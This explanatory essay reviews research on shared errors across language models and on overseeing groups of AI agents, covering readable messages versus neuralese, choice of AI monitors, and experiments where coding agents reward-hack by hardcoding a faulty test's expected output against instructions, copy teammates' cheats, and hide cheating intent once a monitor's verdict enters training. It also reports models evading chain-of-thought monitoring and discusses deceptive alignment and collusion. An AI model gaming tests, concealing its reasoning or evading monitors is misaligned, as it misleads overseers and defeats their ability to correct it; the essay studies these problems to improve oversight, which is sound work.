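Different models can also give similar replies to requests that have no right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 such requests to more than 70 models and used embeddings to measure how similar the replies were. The average similarity between different models' replies to the same request was 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used phrases such as "with bold, eye-catching" to describe a line of phone cases.

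Jiang and colleagues used the similarity of replies to unrelated requests, 0.1 to 0.2, as a baseline. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that two replies to the same request will look similar even if they express different ideas. They measured such pairs and found a typical similarity of about 0.7, with 20 to 32% above 0.8. The replies collected by Jiang and colleagues exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the similarity remains after this correction.

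The best-known example involves metaphors about time. Jiang and colleagues reported two main clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors from 15 newer models, and 80.5% compared time to a river, while the rest used many different images. Metaphors about time were also among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. Neither study asked people for metaphors, and "river" is a common choice in human writing too, so the result doesn't show that models are less varied than people.

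### Why the mistakes coincide

Some shared mistakes come from faults in the test. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) gave 3,076 medical questions to 12 models from six providers. All 12 missed the same 107 questions, and on 94 of these at least eight models gave the same answer. A newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, judged the answer key wrong, outdated or ambiguous in 65 of the 107 cases. No clinicians checked these judgements, and if Claude made the same mistakes as the other models, it would have judged correct answers in the key to be wrong.

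Models may also interpret a question in the same unintended way. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) examined six questions that a panel of four models unanimously got wrong. It set two aside and traced the other four to a shared convention or assumption. On one, every model gave an energy per mole, while the answer key gave the same quantity per gram.

Faulty questions cannot explain all shared mistakes. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) asked 15 open models to estimate quantities that nobody can look up exactly. All 15 overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones. After the researchers removed that common tendency, the correlation between two models' errors was still 0.60 to 0.69. They flagged 5.5% of the answers in the key as possibly wrong, but excluding those questions barely changed the shared error. Models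 from the same family were not noticeably more alike in their errors than other models.

Shared training data plausibly causes much of the rest, since models that learn from the same text can learn the same misconceptions. Training on each other's output could spread mistakes further. Goel and colleagues compared models from different developers partly to avoid this problem, but a developer can train its model on a rival's output. Jiang and colleagues suggest both causes for the similarity they found, but tested neither. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although neither company had announced a connection. Overlapping web data alone probably would not produce such close agreement.

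The evidence that architecture causes shared mistakes is weaker. Kim and colleagues found more agreement between models with the same base architecture, but such models may also share weights or training methods. A preliminary analysis by Goel and colleagues suggests that Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, may not differ enough from it to make errors more diverse. In *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026), models that generate text shared about half of their classification errors, while RoBERTa, an older model that only reads text, separated the categories differently. But RoBERTa also relied more on examples from the task, so its design may not be the reason for the difference.

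To separate these causes, researchers would need to train similar models on different data, and different architectures on the same data. Until someone does this at scale, shared text and copied output are still the most likely explanations for mistakes that remain after the questions are checked, but nobody knows how much each contributes.

### Whether shared mistakes mean shared mechanisms

Goel and colleagues cite an argument by Geirhos and colleagues that models with similar internal mechanisms make similar mistakes, so mistakes can indicate whether mechanisms are similar. The strength of this inference depends on how well other causes can be ruled out. Two models that both name Sydney as Australia's capital may have been trained on the same error and stored it in different ways. If both answer 85 to 36 + 59, it is more likely that both added column by column and dropped the carried 1.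 Even then, they could use different circuits to do so.

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, showed mathematically that simple networks can behave alike while representing their inputs differently, or represent them similarly while behaving differently. But networks whose output must stay nearly the same under small random changes to their weights have much less freedom in how they represent a task. If training favours such networks, similar behaviour would be better evidence of similar representations.

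Measurements of real models are inconclusive. *Convergence Without Understanding* reports that the hidden states of 14 models were more similar on questions that most of them failed (a CKA of 0.897) than on questions that most solved (0.830), though the reverse was true for mathematics. But pairs of models that gave different answers had more similar hidden states than pairs that gave the same answer, so similar hidden states did not reliably lead to the same mistake.

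Gorbett and colleagues used probes to read verdicts on claims from models' hidden states. Errors in these verdicts were at least as correlated across models as errors in the models' written answers, with average correlations of 0.28 and 0.25 respectively. This suggests that some shared mistakes are present inside the models before they write anything. But the probes learned to recognise truth from labelled claims, and similar training could also have made their errors alike.

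## Why overseeing interacting systems depends on these questions

A language model that checks another's work will tend to miss the mistakes that both of them make. It will also miss mistakes if it misunderstands the messages it reads. Oversight therefore depends both on how AI systems communicate and on how alike they are. The argument for this makes four claims:

1. People who oversee agents rely on reading what the agents tell each other.
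2. Reading works only while words keep their usual meaning.
3. Tests of single agents do not predict what a group will do.
4. Methods for inspecting one model serve for others only if the models share principles.

### Reading messages or watching actions

When an agent does something nobody asked for, investigators read what it wrote. Eadicicco (2026), in *What happens if AI agents start speaking their own language?*, describes how staff at the research group METR study an agent's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. Chris Painter, who helps lead METR, worries that investigators may one day open these records and find only numbers. Unlike a message, a chain of thought doesn't need to make sense to another agent, but investigators use both to find out why something happened.

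Schmidt Sciences says that if agents' messages became unreadable, people would find it harder to detect collusion and cheating, and to trace an error in a group's result to its source. It also says a person couldn't take over an agent's job halfway through, because they wouldn't understand what the agents had already agreed.

An overseer could instead ignore the messages and watch what the agents do. Agents cause harm by moving money, deleting files or entering systems, and ordinary software can record or block all of these. Microsoft's policy paper *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) proposes controls of this kind. Every agent would have its own identity, an accountable owner, a defined purpose and only the permissions its task requires. Controls outside the model would enforce those limits and keep records that others could verify. The riskiest systems would also have an external brake that could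 pause or shut down an agent. These controls would work even if nobody understood the messages or the agents were dishonest.

But an action can stay within every limit and still be wrong. Suppose the payment agent may pay invoices of up to £10,000, and it pays invoice 4417, a £6,000 duplicate. The record of actions shows a normal payment. If the checking agent had written "Hold payment 4417", the payment agent ignored or misread the message. If the checking agent had written "4417 is fine", the checking agent made the mistake. The company needs the message to know which agent to fix, and anyone who had understood it in time could have stopped the payment.

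Watching actions works best when a company can define the bad outcome exactly, such as a payment to an account that is not on an approved list. Reading messages helps most when a harmful action looks like a legitimate one. Barez and colleagues also warn that safety measures based on behaviour can fail against deceptive alignment, in which a model with other aims behaves well while people test it. Reading messages only partly solves this, since such a model could write innocent-looking messages too.

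### Requiring plain language

The agents in GlossoGen shortened an instruction to "@D8fB", and the agents in one simulated town gave "clean null" their own meaning. Developers could respond by requiring plain language. Microsoft's draft code of conduct already forbids its models from using neuralese, on the grounds that people can't oversee communication they don't understand.

The main drawback of requiring agents to communicate in readable text is lower efficiency. Scribner cites a July 2026 study in which experimental agents that communicated without words finished tasks four times as fast as agents that used text. Their accuracy was as much as 14.6% higher, and they cut token use by between 70.8% and 83.7%. A hospital or a bank might accept the inefficiency in return for records it can read, but a company with cheaper rivals and less at stake would be tempted to relax the rule.

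Someone with access to the system could fairly easily check a ban on passing vectors, because agents either exchange text or they don't. Changes in what words mean are harder to forbid. A filter for strange strings would catch "@D8fB" but not "clean null", which consists of ordinary English words. Baronchelli therefore argues that overseers should read agents' words alongside their actions to learn what the words have come to mean.

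A regular prediction test could detect changes in how agents use words. Someone who knows the job but not the group's habits reads 20 messages from the log and predicts what each receiver will do. If that person gets 18 right in January and 11 in March, while the agents work as well as before, the agents have probably begun to use words differently. Checking the predictions requires a record of actions as well as messages, so the two kinds of monitoring support each other.

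How developers enforce plain language also matters. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes an experiment in which Baker and colleagues used a monitor to check a model's reasoning for signs of cheating. When the researchers made the monitor's verdict part of the training reward, heavily trained models kept cheating but stopped writing down their intention to do so. Rewarding messages for sounding plain could similarly produce messages that sound plain but omit important information.

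Some models are also becoming harder to monitor through their chain of thought. According to Eadicicco, OpenAI found that its monitoring would be less likely to catch undesirable behaviour in GPT-6 Astra than in older models. Astra could do more without writing out its reasoning and had more control over what it wrote. OpenAI said that if the trend continued, it would lose confidence in its current systems for detecting misbehaviour. Messages between agents may stay informative for longer, because a sender that leaves out too much will fail to inform the receiver as well as any human monitor.

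### How cheating spreads among agents

Developers usually test an agent by itself. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* that nobody can reliably infer a group's behaviour from its members, and that aligning each agent separately does not guarantee that the group will be aligned. In the naming games, a harmless example, groups settled on a letter that single agents had not favoured at first. Vaid found the same kind of difference between single agents and groups in a behaviour that developers want to prevent.

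The behaviour is reward hacking, which means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, so every correct program failed. For example, the task might be to return the largest number in a list, while the test expects 5 for the list 3, 8, 5. An agent could honestly submit a correct program and fail, or stop and report the fault. It could also cheat by adding a line that returns 5 for that exact list, which the instructions explicitly forbade.

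Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it played. About 80% of them ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When Luna agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put them in teams of 4 or 16 for three rounds. Each agent could open a record of the code its teammates had submitted in the previous round. The record labelled a program "accepted" if it had passed the visible tests.

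In the first round, 33% of the agents cheated even though the record was still empty. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team instructions, which explained that code was accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of 68 single agents that received this sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and did not receive the sentence.

Seeing another agent's cheat had a larger effect. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In a live team, this comparison could overstate teammates' influence, because cheats appear more often on problems that make cheating tempting. Vaid therefore also planted records with a set number of accepted cheats. The table shows how many agents cheated.

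| Model | No cheats in the record | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The cheat may have spread because agents took the "accepted" label as permission, or because the code showed them a way to pass. The results support both explanations. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, the share of Luna agents that copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68%. The label clearly had an effect, but most agents still copied the code. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw those cheats in the record also cheated.

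Warnings from honest agents worked better, especially before a cheat had been accepted. When the record contained one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated if they received no warning, 12 did after one warning in the team chat, and 2 did after two. In a separate experiment with a single warning, the cheating rate was 20% when the cheat in the record was unlabelled and 82% when it was labelled as accepted.

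Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours. One planted agent always cheated, 64 planted agents were always honest, and no submission carried a label. On one problem, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. When the honest agents posted warnings, that share reached only 12%. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. But on a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread of cheating depends heavily on the task.

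The live teams and networks contained only copies of Luna, so they don't show how cheating would spread through a mixed group. When Vaid showed an accepted cheat to other models, all the OpenAI models tested and two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, cheated more. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Other Anthropic models may behave differently, since Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat.

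### Whether better tests of single agents would be enough

Tests of single agents can sometimes predict how a group will behave. Many of these experiments tested one agent at a time. Vaid gave the agent a planted record and watched what it did, which any developer could do before releasing a model. Flint and colleagues simulated large naming-game groups from the choices of single agents. But the evidence supports the claim that a test can be badly misleading if it doesn't show the agent other agents' work.

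A simple calculation shows how misleading. Let a be the chance that an agent cheats alone, c the chance that it copies an accepted cheat, and n the number of agents that share a record. The chance that at least one of them cheats in the first round is

q = 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ

and the expected share that cheats in the second round is

qc + (1 − q)a

If a is 0.07 and c is 0.94, as in Vaid's experiments, the second-round share is 29% for a team of 4 and 67% for a team of 16. An ordinary test of one agent would give 7% in both cases. The calculation assumes that the agents act independently at first and that they all read the record. Copies of one model probably tend to cheat on the same problems, which would make the average increase smaller.

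A developer who knows a, c and who sees whose work can therefore predict a good deal from single agents. It is harder to know what to show the agent. Few testers would have thought to vary the sentence about acceptance, which alone was enough to produce cheating. Tests that use material written by people can also mislead. In one experiment, agents copied other agents' cheats in 48 of 84 cases, but the experimenters' own cheats in only 11 of 84.

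The problem is worse when a group develops its own vocabulary, because testers cannot write messages in a language that does not exist yet. They would have to run the group first, then use its messages to test single agents. If the agents belong to several companies, perhaps no single company can run the whole group before the agents interact in real use.

### Studying each model separately

An overseer may also want to look inside the agents, for example with a probe that detects whether a model represents a claim as true. If models share principles, a probe built for one model can help with another. Directions for some concepts transfer between models after a linear conversion, though how well they transfer depends on the concept and the text used to fit the conversion.

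Without shared principles, researchers could in principle still oversee interacting systems, but they would have to study every model from scratch, for example by building separate probes for Qwen and Gemma. This would be slow, and they would have to repeat the work for each new model. A company also usually cannot study another company's model without access to its internal states.

Messages between models add to the work of oversight, because a word's meaning can depend on which models are using it. Ten models can form 45 pairs, and each pair could settle on its own usage. If models interpret messages in broadly similar ways, an overseer could study a few pairs and check the results on the others. If they don't, all 45 may need separate study. Whether models share principles therefore affects the amount of work more than it affects whether oversight is possible, but nobody will oversee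 these systems if the work is too great.

Partial similarity is still useful if overseers test for it. Someone with a probe for dishonest answers in one model could convert it for a second model and try it on a small set of answers known to be honest or dishonest. The test would show whether the converted probe works before anyone relies on it, and a working one would save most of the effort of building a new probe.

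But the more alike models are, the more likely a model used as a monitor is to share the blind spots of the agents it monitors. Common principles therefore make some tools easier to reuse but also make AI monitors less independent.

### Choosing a monitor

A person can rarely read everything a large group of agents writes. Mark Riedl, a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, told CNN that overseeing one could be like monitoring a thousand people all talking out loud. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers the July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which the agents left over 70,000 messages and files. The investigators had to delegate much of their analysis to "often-unreliable AI agents".

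A company that uses a language model to monitor its agents has to decide whether the monitor should come from the same family as the agents. A monitor from another family is less likely to share their mistakes, but it may also be less familiar with how they use words. Suppose the agent and the monitor are each wrong 10% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of ρ, Gorbett and colleagues' formula for shared errors gives a rate of

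0.1 × 0.1 + ρ × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.01 + 0.09ρ

On the broad set of questions, Chen's average correlations were 0.53 within families and 0.46 across them. On the harder set, they were 0.40 and 0.38. Suppose also that the monitor from the same family misreads 2% of messages and the one from another family misreads 10%. These misreading rates and the 10% error rate are invented. The table shows what would happen to every 100 of the agent's errors.

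| Questions | Monitor | Errors the monitor shares | Errors it could catch | Errors it catches after misreadings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad set | Same family | 58 | 42 | 41 |
| Broad set | Another family | 51 | 49 | 44 |
| Harder set | Same family | 46 | 54 | 53 |
| Harder set | Another family | 44 | 56 | 50 |

The monitor from another family does better on the broad set and worse on the harder one. On the harder questions, changing families avoids only two shared errors in every 100, which is too few to make up for the extra misreadings. If its misreading rate were 4% instead of 10%, the monitor from another family would do slightly better on both sets. The calculation somewhat underestimates both monitors, because a monitor and an agent can be wrong in different ways, and the monitor would then notice the disagreement.

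The calculation covers honest mistakes, but agents can also break rules they understand. In Vaid's experiment, the reviewer that rejected 171 of 172 cheats was itself a copy of Luna, so a model that readily cheats in one role can recognise cheating when it has to judge it. Shared blind spots are therefore more dangerous when an agent has a false belief than when it breaks a clear rule. The reviewer still failed to stop the cheating, because other agents could see the code it had rejected.

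Using a monitor closely related to the agent carries further risks. As the CAPA comparisons showed, judges tend to give higher scores to models that make mistakes similar to their own. If the monitor shares the agent's base model and its developer trained it on the agent's output, it could also pick up some of the agent's traits through subliminal learning.

The company could choose between the monitors by planting 100 known faults in copies of its agents' real logs, then counting how many faults each monitor finds and how many false alarms it raises. The faults should include honest mistakes, deliberate violations and messages in the group's own shorthand. If the two monitors miss different faults, running both may be worthwhile. If they miss the same ones, a third language model may not help much, and the company would do better to add a different kind of check, such as comparing each payment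 with the supplier's account.

### What institutions ask for

Schmidt Sciences wants controlled, repeatable experiments on how agents' languages develop and pass to new agents, and released GlossoGen as an open platform for running them. Vaid recommends that developers test agents that can see other agents' graded work. A system should also accept a program only after it passes tests the agents cannot see, and honest agents should be able to warn the team before the system accepts it. Lee and colleagues, who study agent societies, suggest that platforms where agents meet could develop audits of whole groups.

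Microsoft asks for much more. Besides controls on individual agents, it wants governments to test the most advanced models before release and to set limits on AI that carries out AI research with little human involvement. Baronchelli reports that Microsoft would make people's ability to monitor such agents a condition for giving them more autonomy in that research. The company's plan for federal lawmakers, as summarised by Giella (2026), in *Microsoft warns AI companies can’t be trusted to police themselves*, has five steps:

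- legal limits on the most dangerous capabilities
- safety regulation of advanced models, including government evaluations
- measures across the industry to prevent misuse, such as requiring cloud providers to know who their customers are
- preparation for AI incidents
- international cooperation

None of these steps specifically covers how agents communicate, although the company's warning about neuralese received much of the public attention.

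Spider's Web's *Microsoft* (2026), an article on a Polish technology site, presents the public reaction as a panic without evidence. Like Scribner, it points out that Brad Smith's post gives no evidence of neuralese outside research. It also describes the post as lobbying, because Microsoft wants Congress to pass a federal AI safety law in the first half of 2027. The article doubts that agents are already exchanging vectors, but accepts that if they did, their operators could not tell from the logs why a system had made a decision.

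SmarterArticles similarly rejects most of the conclusions people drew from reports of a secret language in Emergence's towns. It still agrees with Emergence co-founder Satya Nitta that being able to observe agents is not the same as understanding them.

The sceptics are right that there is little public evidence of neuralese in everyday use, at least in the original sense of vectors passed between agents. That weakens the case for treating it as an emergency, but groups of agents are worth studying even without neuralese. In Vaid's experiments, cheating spread among agents that shared ordinary code and English notes, which a person could have read at any time.
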